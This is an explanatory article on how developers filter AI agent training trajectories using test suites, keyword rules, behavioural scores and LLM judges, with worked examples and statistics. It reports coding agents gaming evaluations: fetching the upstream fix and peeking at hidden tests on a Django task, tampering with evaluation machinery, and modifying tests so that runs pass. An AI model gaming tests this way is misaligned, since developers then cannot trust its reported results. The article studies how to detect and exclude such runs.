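# Rule-Based and LLM-Judged Filtering of Agent Training Trajectories

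## What it means to filter training trajectories

Trajectory filtering is the stage in training an AI agent when developers decide which recorded attempts the next model will learn from. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands or search the web, then acts on the results. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses. Developers collect thousands of trajectories, and many are poor examples because the agent gave up, broke something, or reached the right result in a way that another model shouldn't copy. Some developers filter trajectories with fixed, programmed rules, others prompt a language model to judge each attempt, and many do both.

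### One run, three verdicts

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a run on which these methods give different results. FrogNano is a small coding agent from Microsoft Research, and the run comes from its evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. In this task, the default sort order in Django, a Python web framework, was interfering with how certain database queries grouped their results.

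The agent took 64 steps. At step 14 it searched the project's history and found an older commit on the same subject, as a human developer might. At step 27 it fetched the GitHub pull request in which Django's maintainers had fixed the issue, which gave it both the fix and the new test. At step 31 it tried to run that test by name, although the evaluation hides the test from the agent. The code it submitted is identical to the maintainers' fix.

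A test suite would keep this run because the patch passes. Keyword rules that search the commands for signs of cheating would drop it, correctly, because of step 27, but they also flag the harmless history search at step 14. The extra flag doesn't change the outcome here, but such flags are a serious problem over a whole evaluation, where the rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs and further review confirmed only 31 of those as reward hacking (obtaining a passing score without doing the task as intended).

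That further review was the work of an LLM judge, a language model that Kim and colleagues prompted with the official patch, the submitted patch, the suspicious commands and a long written rubric. Under the rubric, reading a commit older than the starting point is ordinary debugging, while fetching the upstream fix for the same issue is a violation. So step 14 is innocent and step 27 settles the matter. Kim and colleagues list the run as a confirmed hack that could plausibly have changed the score. (A caption elsewhere in the same work states that no hacking attempt succeeded in the end, which is hard to square with this case.)

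Cheating is only one way for a passing run to be a bad example. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes another Django task, a one-line fix, on which an agent running OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model spent 100 steps. The tests passed at step 43, but the agent kept wandering through the same directories for 57 more steps. Filtering by test results would keep this run too, and a keyword list for cheating would find nothing in it. A length limit would remove it, along with any long run that needed its length. An LLM judge would probably drop it if the rubric mentions wasted effort. Otherwise, the result depends on how the judging model happens to treat wasted effort, and much of the difficulty with judges comes from this dependence.

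### Where the filter sits

The usual pipeline has a teacher, a filter and a student. The teacher is the model that generates the trajectories; it may be a stronger model, or an earlier version of the student. The filter selects. The student then learns to imitate what is left, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on chosen examples. In its standard form SFT minimises

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

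where a_t is the agent's action at step t, h_t is everything that came before it in the trajectory, and π_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to that action. The sum runs over every step of every kept trajectory. Nothing in it marks step 27 of the Django run as worse than step 26. Once a trajectory is in the set, plain SFT pushes the student toward all of its actions alike, so the filter is the developer's main chance to object.

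Often the developer has the teacher attempt each task several times and trains only on the attempts that pass a filter, a method called rejection sampling. The most common filter is an outcome filter, a rule that keeps a trajectory only if its final result passes a check such as a test suite. Sahoo and colleagues note that well-known collections of coding trajectories, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, commonly select trajectories by whether they pass. Their scoring method classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs by eight models as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent retried blindly, broke and re-fixed things, didn't check its work, or worked in a disordered sequence. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models, so how much an outcome filter misses depends heavily on the teacher. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) notes that a trajectory can pass the tests even if it stops before the agent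 has submitted anything. Its pipeline therefore removes such runs with a structural rule, then removes others with a keyword rule for leaked hints, before an LLM judge assesses the rest.

A filter's recall is the share of bad trajectories it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of good ones it removes by mistake. If a developer had used Kim and colleagues' keyword rules as a filter and discarded every flagged run, they would have lost 515 of the evaluation's 2,468 runs that the judge did not confirm as hacks, a false-positive rate of about 21%. Recall is harder to measure because the judge read only flagged runs, so any hack that matched no rule went uncounted. The 21% figure also depends on the judge being right about the 31 runs it confirmed as hacks.

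The meaning of "false positive" varies. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to score coding agents, it means a wrong solution that passes the tests, and so a bad trajectory that the filter keeps.

### How two surveys sort the filters

*A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao et al., 2025) divides filters into three classes by the source of the judgment. Environment-based filters use the task's own signal of success or failure. They are easy to build, but they mostly check the final result, so faulty steps can go undetected and accumulate. Human or rule-based filters apply criteria written in advance or have a person inspect the trajectories. In the survey's assessment, they are reliable and easy to interpret, but their rules are complicated to design. Model-based filters use a language model to score trajectories, which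 saves labour but makes the result depend on the model's reliability and biases.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classifies filtering methods differently, listing rules, structure-based scoring (computed from the shape of the interaction), LLM judges, and self-scoring, where a model assesses its own trajectories. One self-scoring system drops the runs in which the model noticed that it had failed. The paper also separates filtering from correction, in which developers repair a faulty trajectory instead of discarding it, and notes that some systems filter single steps rather than whole runs.

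Test suites and keyword lists both count as rules in a comparison of rules with judges, because both are fixed programs. An outcome filter is a rule applied to the end of the trajectory.

The line between rule-based and model-based filtering is less clear than either survey suggests. Du and colleagues class selection by perplexity as a human or rule-based filter, even though perplexity is a language model's measure of how predictable a text is. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model studies the outputs of past steps and writes rules for spotting suspicious ones. Those rules then run as ordinary, deterministic code on every new trajectory, ahead of a judge.

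### What selection does to the mix

Filtering changes what a training set is made of, and a short formula gives the change. Let p(x) be the share of the pool that consists of trajectories of kind x, and let a(x) be the acceptance rate, the share of that kind which the filter keeps. The share of x in the kept set is then

q(x) = p(x) a(x) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x′) a(x′)

or, more briefly, q(x) is proportional to p(x)a(x). Z is the overall acceptance rate. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), for instance, an LLM judge kept 2,871 of 4,413 trajectories, so Z was about 0.65. Recall and the false-positive rate fit the same notation: recall is 1 − a(bad), and the false-positive rate is 1 − a(good).

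Suppose 20% of the trajectories in a pool are verbose, and a filter accepts 60% of the verbose ones and 40% of the others. The accepted verbose trajectories make up 12% of the original pool (0.20 × 0.60), and the other accepted trajectories make up 32% (0.80 × 0.40). One round of filtering therefore raises the verbose share from 20% to 27.3% (0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32)).

The acceptance rates affect the mix only through their ratio, so a much stricter filter that accepted 6% of verbose trajectories and 4% of the others would also produce a set that is 27.3% verbose. A filter that accepts every kind at the same rate shrinks the set without changing the mix. No filter can add a behaviour that the teacher never produced, since q(x) is zero wherever p(x) is.

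The formula also applies whatever the reason for the difference in acceptance rates. Verbose runs could make up more of the filtered set because they solve more tasks, even if no rule or judge favours verbosity. *The Verification Horizon* gives figures for two kinds of cheating that show the effect with an ordinary test suite. In the Qwen Team's training runs, the agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for attempts overall. If the team had kept only the passing attempts, solution retrieval would have risen to about 5.2% of the set. Attempts to tamper with the evaluation machinery would have fallen from 8.25% to about 5.7%, because they passed only 41.47% of the time.

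Filtering by outcome changes the mix of tasks in the training set as well as the mix of behaviours. If the teacher makes ten attempts at each of two tasks and solves one nine times and the other once, an outcome filter keeps nine examples of the easy task and one of the hard task. Kim and colleagues ran into this in a side experiment when they built a fine-tuning set from successful runs, and they thinned the set so that easier tasks would not crowd out harder ones.

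The process described so far is a single round. If the student becomes the next teacher, selection starts again from a pool of trajectories that the first round has already changed, and Li and colleagues warn that models in such a loop can keep reinforcing their own biases.

### Inductive bias, noise and self-preference

In machine learning, inductive bias usually means the assumptions that lead a learning algorithm to choose one generalisation over another when both fit the training data. A straight line and a wiggly curve can pass through the same five points, but a method that prefers the line will predict a different sixth point from one that prefers the curve. Every learning method has some inductive bias, because data alone never determine which generalisation to choose.

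For judges, the useful sense is narrower and covers only the preferences a model applies where its instructions and the evidence leave the verdict open. For example, two honest runs on the Django issue might end in the same correct patch, but in one the agent writes a paragraph of explanation before each command and in the other it writes almost nothing. The rubric covers cheating and correctness but not prose. If the judge keeps the wordier run more often over many such pairs, it is applying its own preference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for twelve biases, including length. Such a preference isn't always a fault. If the rubric's author forgot to ask for checking, a judge that favours the agent that checked its work is doing what the developer would have wanted. No rubric covers everything, and a large part of the reason for using a model is that it can fill the gaps sensibly.

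A judge may also make random errors, which have no consistent direction, and give different verdicts on the same trajectory when asked twice. If one verdict in ten flips at random in the worked example, the acceptance rates move from 60% and 40% to 58% and 42%, and the verbose share of the kept set falls from 27.3% to 25.7%. Noise makes the filter less accurate and brings the mix of kept trajectories closer to that of the original pool.

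Noise and stable preferences in a judge also need different remedies. *HyperTool* (2026) describes a pipeline that queries its judge several times and keeps only the trajectories that win a majority, to reduce the variance of single verdicts. Voting helps with noise, but it doesn't correct a stable preference and can amplify one. If 20% of trajectories are verbose, and the judge accepts a verbose trajectory with probability 0.6 on each independent call and any other with probability 0.4, a single call produces a kept set that is 27.3% verbose. A majority vote over three calls accepts 64.8% of the verbose trajectories and 35.2% of the others, which raises the verbose share to 31.5%.

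Comparing a judge's decisions with those of a second model is a stronger check. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, two judges from different developers, GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, agreed on 91% of 100 sampled trajectories. This is decent evidence against heavy noise and against a large quirk in only one of the models, but it can't rule out a preference that both share.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of a related model, above its merit. *Rule2Text* (2025), which uses a language model to grade explanations, calls it self-enhancement bias. A judge that favours its own trajectories when they are in fact better is not showing self-preference. Self-preference can also arise without the judge recognising its own output. If a model writes long explanations and rates long explanations highly, it will favour its own work because of the style. An experimenter has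 to hold the style fixed and vary the author to separate this effect from self-recognition.

### Why neither kind of filter is neutral

Developers who prefer programmed checks often say they want to avoid the noise in language models' judgments. *LAM SIMULATOR* (2025), a system for generating tool-use trajectories, checks them with code to avoid the inconsistent evaluations that its developers associate with language models. Its filter keeps a trajectory if the agent made no errors or corrected each tool error in its next action. Anyone can read this rule and predict which trajectories it will keep. The rule also reflects a judgment about what counts as good work, since it discards a trajectory if the agent investigates for two steps before fixing its mistake.

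The rule-based method in *AgentLens* scores the whole process, not just the final result, without using a language model. It compares each run with a map built from other passing runs on the same task, and it rewards orderly progress from exploring to editing to testing. Of the 122 runs it marked as Lucky Passes, Sahoo and colleagues classify 15 as valid solutions that took an unusual route. A developer who filtered on this score would therefore favor typical solutions, intentionally or not.

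*The Verification Horizon* describes a trade-off among scalability, coverage of the user's intent, and resistance to gaming. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. LLM judges also scale and capture more of that intent, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Human experts capture intent well and are hard to game, but there are never enough of them.

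Developers choose between rules, which are transparent but shallow, and LLM judges, which take in more of the trajectory but add preferences nobody wrote down. Both change the mix of what the student imitates. A careful reader can often work out the direction of a rule's effect from its code and a look at the pool, but developers have to measure a judge's effect and then find out how much of it carries over into the student's behaviour after training.

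## Writing rule-based filters

Rule pipelines for agent trajectories usually start with checks a parser can do and end with measures of how the agent behaved. Two pipelines from overlapping teams at Renmin University of China and the company BOSS Zhipin cover most of this sequence. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects attempts at software issues in containers, which are isolated environments where a project's code and tests can run. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the containers with language models that predict what the code would have printed. The main student in both is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, and the teachers are two stronger models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.

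Most rules check one trajectory at a time. A trajectory has to pass all of them, so their order doesn't affect the result, but running the fastest ones first saves compute. Order does affect the result for rules that compare several attempts at the same task, such as a difficulty filter.

### From parsing to submission

An agent acts by writing a structured request, typically a tool name and arguments, and the environment can't carry out a request it can't parse. Song and colleagues discard any trajectory that contains an unparsable call, or several calls where the format allows only one, and so do Sun and colleagues. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, an NVIDIA project, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) are stricter. They require exactly one tool call in every turn and drop a trajectory if the agent makes three or more errors with the file editor.

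A call can parse and still be invalid. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that asked to see lines 345 to 381 of a file with 380 lines. They repaired such calls as the agent made them, by clipping the range or converting text to numbers. In a test on 100 tasks, switching the repair off lowered the share of attempts that gave a valid trajectory from 30% to 29% and raised the average length from 62.5 to 66.6 turns. The repair mainly saved turns, which a filter applied afterwards could not have done.

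Developers can also forbid calls that work. Ludwig and colleagues wanted trajectories in which the teacher fixes a bug by reading code, without running any. The teacher often ran code despite its instructions, so they wrote a rule that parses every shell command and drops the trajectory if any command is not on a list of 41 permitted names. The rule removed 35% of the attempts.

Rules can also limit a run's time and length. Sun and colleagues drop runs in which a command timed out, as well as runs longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Song and colleagues use the same length limits, explaining that longer runs were only 5% of the successful ones but risked exhausting memory during training. This is a sensible reason, but it is unrelated to how well the agent worked. Other pipelines set different limits. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains data-analysis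 agents, keeps runs of 256 to 32,000 tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model for mathematics and agent tasks, limits its coding trajectories to 64,000 tokens.

The last simple check is whether the agent finished. Sun and colleagues require a final submission, and the *ZGCM-1* pipeline also rejects runs whose closing message still describes work in progress. This rule discards some correct solutions. During reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, Song and colleagues tested the code from runs that had hit a limit without submitting. About 24.3% of those runs had already solved the issue. The agents had mostly kept testing a fix that worked, or had written tests so strict that their own fix failed them. The team solved this by forcing a submission and giving half the usual reward. Dropping such runs is easier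 to defend in imitation learning, because a student that copies them will also learn not to stop.

### Passing tests and task difficulty

*SWE-Master* uses each project's real test suite as its outcome filter. *SWE-World* also filters on test results, but a language model predicts them because there is no container to run the tests in. The model reads the patch, the tests and the official fix, then writes the test report it expects and gives a verdict. On held-out runs, the 32-billion-parameter version of this model agreed with the real tests about 75% of the time, and about 22% of the patches it passed would have failed them. Sun and colleagues trained one student on 5,700 trajectories from this simulated environment and another on 5,700 from real containers, with the same teachers and prompts. The first resolved 52.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and the second 51.4%, a difference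 of four issues out of 500. The model's errors therefore did no visible harm here, but a step labelled as a test can be a model's guess, which matters to anyone who wants a filter that consults no model.

After the outcome filter, many pipelines still have too many easy tasks. In 2025, the cloud company Nebius released *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, whose dataset has 32,161 successful trajectories for only 3,792 resolved issues, an average of more than eight per issue. Song and colleagues use a difficulty filter to remove easy tasks. The teacher attempts each issue between 3 and 12 times, and the filter keeps only issues with both successes and failures. Developers have to compute success rates before they discard the failures, because afterwards every remaining issue appears to have a success rate of 100%.

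The outcome filter already removes every trajectory for issues that the teacher never solves, so the difficulty filter's only additional effect is to remove issues that the teacher always solves. How many it removes depends on the number of attempts. If the teacher solves an issue with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds on all N attempts is p^N. An issue with a 90% success rate has a 73% chance of removal after three attempts, but only a 28% chance after twelve. Developers who vary the number of attempts between issues therefore apply different standards of "too easy" to them.

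Song and colleagues tested the difficulty filter by training one model on the filtered set and another on a random sample of all the correct trajectories. The first resolved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 54.2%. Both averaged almost the same number of turns (93.6 and 94.6). Since every trajectory in both sets had passed its tests, the gain must come from the mix of tasks rather than from correctness.

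Difficulty may not explain all of the improvement, because the filters also changed the mix of sources. They cut the three collections in the training set very unevenly. R2E-Gym, a set of synthetic tasks from 10 code repositories, fell from 18,398 successful trajectories to 2,462, and its share of the total dropped from 53% to 20%. SWE-rebench, which has real issues from 1,429 repositories, fell only from 10,861 to 7,157, and its share rose from 31% to 57%. SWE-bench Verified also consists of real issues, so some of the improvement could come from greater realism and variety. A comparison within a single collection would separate these effects from that of difficulty. The 3.6-point improvement also amounts to only 18 issues, and each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so the result is encouraging but not firm.

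### Scoring how the agent worked

The rules so far can't distinguish between two passing attempts at the same moderately hard issue. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tested whether simple computed measures of behaviour can. The study starts from 67,074 trajectories, of which 32,161 resolved their issue, the same counts as in the Nebius dataset. Han first kept only trajectories that passed the tests, were at least 90% complete, and had a structure that parsed. This left all 32,161 resolved trajectories, so the completeness and parsing checks removed nothing that the tests had not. Those two checks take little compute and might be useful on a messier pool.

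Han then scored each surviving trajectory on four measures:

- **Error-retry.** Count the times the agent takes an action, gets output containing "Traceback", "Error" or "failed", and then uses the same tool again. Cap the count at 10 and invert it, so that fewer loops give a higher score.
- **Step-count ratio.** Divide the number of steps by the median for the same task, limit extreme values, and invert the result.
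- **Action diversity.** Take the Shannon entropy of the action types, a quantity that is highest when the agent uses all types equally often, and scale it to a standard range.
- **Observation use.** List the file names and error names that appear in the environment's responses, and take the fraction that the agent refers to in later actions.

The Efficiency score is the average of error-retry and step-count ratio, the Style score is the average of action diversity and observation use, and the composite is the average of the two scores. Each measure therefore has a nominal weight of one quarter, but error-retry affects the ranking most because it varies most across trajectories. Its standard deviation is 0.286, compared with 0.063 for step-count ratio, 0.046 for action diversity and 0.118 for observation use. If the measures are roughly independent, error-retry accounts for about 80% of the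 variance in the composite.

Han fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct 16 times with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Nine runs compared choosing trajectories at random, resolved only, by highest composite score, and by lowest composite score, at up to three sizes (500, 1,000 and 2,000 trajectories). Two runs ranked trajectories by Style alone or Efficiency alone, four left out one measure each, and one used only error-retry. Han evaluated the models by cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to what the agent wrote in held-out trajectories. The three test sets had 200 trajectories each: one from the top 10% by composite score, one at random from the rest, and one from the bottom 10%.

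| Training data | Loss on top-scored test set | Loss on random test set | Loss on bottom-scored test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500 | 0.4737 | 0.4875 | 0.5232 |
| Top-scored, 500 | 0.4704 | 0.4878 | 0.5260 |
| Bottom-scored, 500 | 0.4869 | 0.4916 | 0.5185 |
| Random, 1,000 | 0.4140 | 0.4266 | 0.4571 |
| Top-scored, 1,000 | 0.4106 | 0.4284 | 0.4624 |
| Random, 2,000 | 0.3871 | 0.3939 | 0.4190 |
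| Top-scored, 2,000 | 0.3732 | 0.3943 | 0.4269 |

Han's main results come from the top-scored test set. At 500 examples, top-scored data beat random data by 0.7%, which was not statistically significant. At 2,000, the gap was 3.6% and significant (p = 0.016). Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 examples cut the loss by about 12.7%, so at these sizes adding trajectories helped far more than choosing better-scoring ones. Error-retry alone did about as well as the full score (0.4714 against 0.4704 at 500 examples), which is unsurprising because it makes up so much of that score. Removing error-retry hurt performance more than removing any other single measure, but none of these ablations reached significance. At 500 examples, keeping only resolved trajectories did no better than random selection.

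The 3.6% advantage does not carry over to the other two test sets. On randomly chosen trajectories, the models trained on 2,000 top-scored and 2,000 random examples are nearly equal (0.3943 and 0.3939). On the bottom-scored set, the model trained on top-scored data is about 1.9% worse, and at 500 examples the model trained on bottom-scored data does best. Each student predicts best the kind of trajectory it trained on. This is good evidence that a simple score can shape what a student imitates, but much weaker evidence that the score selects better training data, because the same score chose both the training data and the test set on which the model trained on top-scored data did better.

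Loss is also a proxy, since a student can get better at predicting the teacher's next words without solving more issues. Han checked the proxy on four models by comparing their first actions with the teacher's. Ranking the models by loss and by how well their first actions matched gave the same order, but four models are too few for even perfect agreement to reach conventional significance (the smallest possible p is about 0.083). None of the 16 fine-tuned models produced a well-formed tool call in the required format, however low its loss. Han attributes this to the training data, where such calls made up at most 3% of the agent's turns.

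Han used loss because 7-billion-parameter models resolve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, too few to compare filters. That is true of the model before training, but Ludwig and colleagues trained the same base model on about 313,000 trajectories, and it resolved 52.7%. Behavioural scores could therefore be tested by resolve rate at this size, though this would need much more data than Han used. Han's results come from one 7B model and one pool. Each test set had 200 trajectories, but detecting a 0.7% gap reliably would take about 2,800.

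### How rules fail

Keyword rules match text regardless of why it is there. Suppose an agent searches Django's code for the definition of `ValidationError`, then opens one of the files with the same shell tool. Because the search results contain the word "Error", a plain text match counts an error followed by a retry, although nothing went wrong. Good debugging can trigger even more of these matches, because an agent that reproduces a bug before fixing it produces a traceback on purpose, and may do so several times, while an agent that guesses at a fix produces none.

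Tao and colleagues also search for error messages with fixed patterns, but they exempt errors that come from reproducing a bug or running test files. They keep the trajectory and exclude only the faulty step from the training loss. The student still sees that step as context, so it learns the recovery without being trained on the mistake. With this masking, their 8-billion-parameter model went from 40.2% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and the 32-billion-parameter one from 50.4% to 52.6%. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) argues for keeping runs in which the agent recognises an error, gets back to valid interaction and makes progress, because they are useful demonstrations of error correction. A filter that only counts errors would treat these runs the same as runs in which the agent never recovers. *VeriGraph* tolerates local mistakes that the agent later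 corrects or safely bypasses, and drops a run for unreliable code only when more than half of its code cells fail.

A permitted list has the opposite weakness, because it fails on whatever its author forgot. Ludwig and colleagues print the code of their rule, so a reader can look for gaps. For the command `xargs`, which passes a list of items to another command, the code takes the next word to be the name of that other command. In `xargs grep` the next word is `grep`, which is on the list. In `xargs -0 grep`, an equally harmless search, the next word is the option `-0`, which is not, and the whole trajectory goes. (Lists of forbidden words can similarly penalise one style of writing over another.)

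Thresholds tend to remove a larger share of runs on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Tao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the number of turns and the share of issues resolved, and Song and colleagues saw the same decline in all four of their collections. Suppose a tenth of the passing runs in a pool come from hard tasks, and a turn limit removes 30% of those but only 2% of the others. The limit removes less than 5% of all runs, but it cuts the hard tasks' share of the set from 10% to about 7.4%. Han's step-count ratio avoids this problem by comparing each run with others on the same task. The error-retry count does not avoid it, because a 90-step run has more chances to collect ten loops than a 20-step run.

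A run can also pass its tests even though the agent used a bad method, as in the 100-step Django run that Sahoo and colleagues describe, or in runs where the agent changed the tests. Ludwig and colleagues drop any trajectory that edits a file belonging to the official tests. When Tao and colleagues removed low-quality passing runs, including those in which the agent cheated by modifying tests, the set shrank from 14,600 to 14,100 and the student's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. That gain is three issues out of 500, too small to establish much.

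Developers can find all three failures by reading samples of both dropped and kept trajectories. False keyword matches are among the dropped ones, and they are quick to spot if the filter saves the line that triggered it, which turns out to be a search result, a class name or a planned test failure. A threshold that penalises hard tasks also shows up among the dropped trajectories, as long runs from the same few tasks that end in correct patches. Listing the tasks that have lost every trajectory also helps. Ludwig and colleagues started with about 180,000 tasks, and for 30,000 of them no attempt met their criteria. A bad method behind a passing test shows up only among the kept trajectories. If a reader finds no bad runs in a sample of 60 kept ones, the true share of bad runs could still be about 5%.

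It is worth counting rejections separately for each reason. Of 34,269 coding trajectories with a working test environment, the *ZGCM-1* pipeline rejected 3,355 in its first pass: 3,067 for containing private file paths, 254 for text that resembled passwords or keys, and 34 for the unfinished closing messages. More than nine in ten rejections had nothing to do with how well the agent worked. The three figures add up to the total, so each rejected trajectory is counted under only one reason. If a pipeline stops at the first rule a trajectory breaks, the counts for later rules will be too low, so it is better to record every rule broken.

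### What speaks for rules

Rules take so little compute that they can run on every trajectory. Ludwig and colleagues filtered more than a million trajectories down to 600,000, and the *ZGCM-1* pipeline screened 318,115 that had no test environment. Running a test suite takes far more compute than matching a pattern, but the teacher's environment often produces the test results anyway.

Rule-based filters also give the same trajectory the same verdict every time, so a developer who raises a limit from 100 turns to 120 can list exactly which additional trajectories the filter now keeps. The rules can also be inspected. The `xargs` gap is a flaw, but someone who didn't write the rule can find it in a few minutes and fix it in one line, which nobody can do with a preference inside a language model.

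A fixed program uses no model at filtering time, so it can't favor trajectories that came from a related model. Simple rules can also work better than learned ones. Tao and colleagues wanted to train a student on easier tasks first, so they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to estimate difficulty. It was correct on 70% of held-out cases. Sorting by the number of turns in the trajectory instead took much less compute and gave a student that scored 0.5 points higher. Half a point proves little about which method is more accurate, but it suggests that the fine-tuned model wasn't worth the extra compute.

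The rules still reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote them. Han weighted the four measures equally to avoid tuning them after the fact, but the resulting score mostly counts retries. Song and colleagues assumed that a student learns little from issues its teacher always solves. The 100-turn limit was chosen to save memory, but it also builds in an assumption about how long good work takes. A language model may even have written the rule, as in the production system from the previous section. In that case, the model's preferences enter only when the rule is written, and developers can at least read them in the rule.

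## Building an LLM judge to select trajectories

With an LLM judge, the developer writes a prompt instead of a program, and a model interprets that prompt anew for every trajectory. Nobody can tell from the prompt alone how the model will treat a borderline trajectory. The developer still decides what the judge sees, what counts as a good trajectory, whether it judges whole trajectories or single steps, what form the verdict takes, where the cut-off lies, and which model does the judging.

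### What the judge sees

TerminalHorizon, the data pipeline in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, shows its judge the complete conversation between agent and terminal but withholds the final reward. Its developers wanted the judge to evaluate the process, since a run can pass by using a leaked answer or fail despite a good diagnosis. Without the reward, the judge can't be sure whether the work succeeded, and an agent's confident closing message may mislead it. The developers therefore instruct the judge not to treat the agent's reasoning as evidence that anything happened, and to check the commands and their output.

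By contrast, Kim and colleagues' judge for FrogNano needed just the two patches and the suspicious commands, because it only had to decide whether a run had cheated. A judge that decides whether a run is a good example needs to see more of the run.

The judge needs special instructions in some environments. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate apps through APIs, the commands that let one program use another. A language model made up every app's responses, including the songs, orders and contacts. A judge that checked those details against its own knowledge would reject good trajectories, so Lee and colleagues told it not to use outside facts.

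The format of the trajectory also matters. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a toolkit for testing judges, can show the judge either a compact list of tool calls and their results or a full trace that adds the agent's thoughts. The list is shorter and leaves out persuasive prose, but it also hides the reasoning that a student model would learn to imitate.

### What counts as a good trajectory

Suppose an agent spends 40 turns tracing a server fault to its cause, tries two repairs that don't work, then stops and accurately reports what it couldn't fix. Published rubrics differ on whether to train a student model on this run.

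TerminalHorizon's judge could keep it. The rubric has three criteria:

- **Validity.** The run is coherent, each action can be matched to its output, and the solution doesn't depend on leaked answers or tampering.
- **Environment-grounded progress.** The agent uses files, errors and test results to decide what to do next.
- **Multi-turn training value.** The steps build on each other in a way worth learning, with no credit for length alone.

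Under this rubric, the judge does not drop runs just because they failed. The developers collected two runs on each of 1,535 tasks and kept 2,852 of them, so the judge dropped only about 7%.

They also forbid the judge from using keyword counts, command counts or excerpts instead of reading the run. Otherwise, a model might base its verdict on how often the word "error" appears, which would produce the same kind of false matches as a keyword rule and cost much more. An instruction can't guarantee careful reading, but the judge must also give two to four pieces of evidence from the trajectory, which a person can check.

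The judge in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four behavioural dimensions and would probably keep the run too. Adaptability means changing the approach after an error instead of repeating a command with small tweaks. Groundedness means heeding actual results rather than assuming success. Persistence means looking for a workaround before giving up, which two attempted repairs would probably satisfy. The last dimension, explicit refusal, excludes every run in which the agent declines the task. This keeps the student cooperative but also removes any example of an agent rightly declining, which may matter because security is one of the dataset's ten domains. Peng and colleagues describe the filter without naming the judging model or a cut-off, so another team could use the same four dimensions and end up with a much stricter or looser filter.

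Lee and colleagues would drop the run, because their judge asks whether the agent solved the task correctly and completely. For trajectories in the style of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, they set nine requirements. The agent must:

1. read an API's documentation before calling it;
2. retrieve any earlier activity that the task refers to;
3. break the task into sensible steps;
4. pass information correctly from one call to the next;
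5. take every parameter from the task, the documentation or earlier output;
6. go through all the pages of a list when the task needs them;
7. finish properly, with the right answer if the task asks for one;
8. avoid redundant calls;
9. avoid irrelevant actions.

The first requirement repeats an instruction from the agent's own prompt, and a short program could check it. The eighth is less precise because the prompt adds that minor inefficiencies are acceptable. It doesn't specify how many repeated calls count as minor, so the judgment depends on the model's inductive bias. The list also doesn't transfer easily to other tasks. Lee and colleagues had to write a different list of seven requirements for office tasks, where success often means producing the right file.

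ClawTrack, a benchmark from the Chinese company Meituan, would also exclude the failed run. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, keep a trajectory for training only if its outcome is correct and its process score is at least 0.65. The judge scores each turn from 0 to 1 on goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v), and the score for the turn is

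s = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

The process score is the average over all turns. Because g multiplies all the other terms, a turn spent on the wrong goal scores badly even if the agent carries it out well. A turn scores 0.6 if it gets full marks for goal alignment and use of information, half marks for efficiency and none for verification.

Averaging turn scores can hide a single disastrous action. In a 40-turn run, one turn with a score of zero lowers the average by at most 0.025, so an agent could delete the wrong directory once and still clear the threshold if the final outcome passed. A developer who worries about such actions needs a separate veto for them. ClawTrack's benchmark scoring sets the task score to zero for a severe safety violation, but its process score has no such veto.

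Wu and colleagues also wrote rubrics for individual tasks, with about 39 items each. Human experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks, and a language model drafted the rest from those examples, with human review. The items depend on the stage of the work, so the judge doesn't mark down an agent for failing to verify results while it is still exploring. These rubrics leave the judge much less to interpret than a general heading such as "efficiency" does, though some of the interpretation now falls to the model that drafts them.

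### Judging steps instead of whole runs

A whole-run verdict treats the 40-turn diagnosis as all good or all bad. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, let the student learn from part of it. They worked with SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 coding trajectories of which 61% failed their tests and would normally go to waste. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep every step of the runs that pass the tests.
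2. Give each failed run to a critic, a language model that first works out an ideal short solution and then labels every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. The critic isn't told whether the run passed.
3. Give harmful steps a weight of 0 in the training loss and all other steps a weight of 1.
4. Train on both groups together.

In the notation used earlier for supervised fine-tuning, the loss becomes

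L(θ) = − Σ w_t log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

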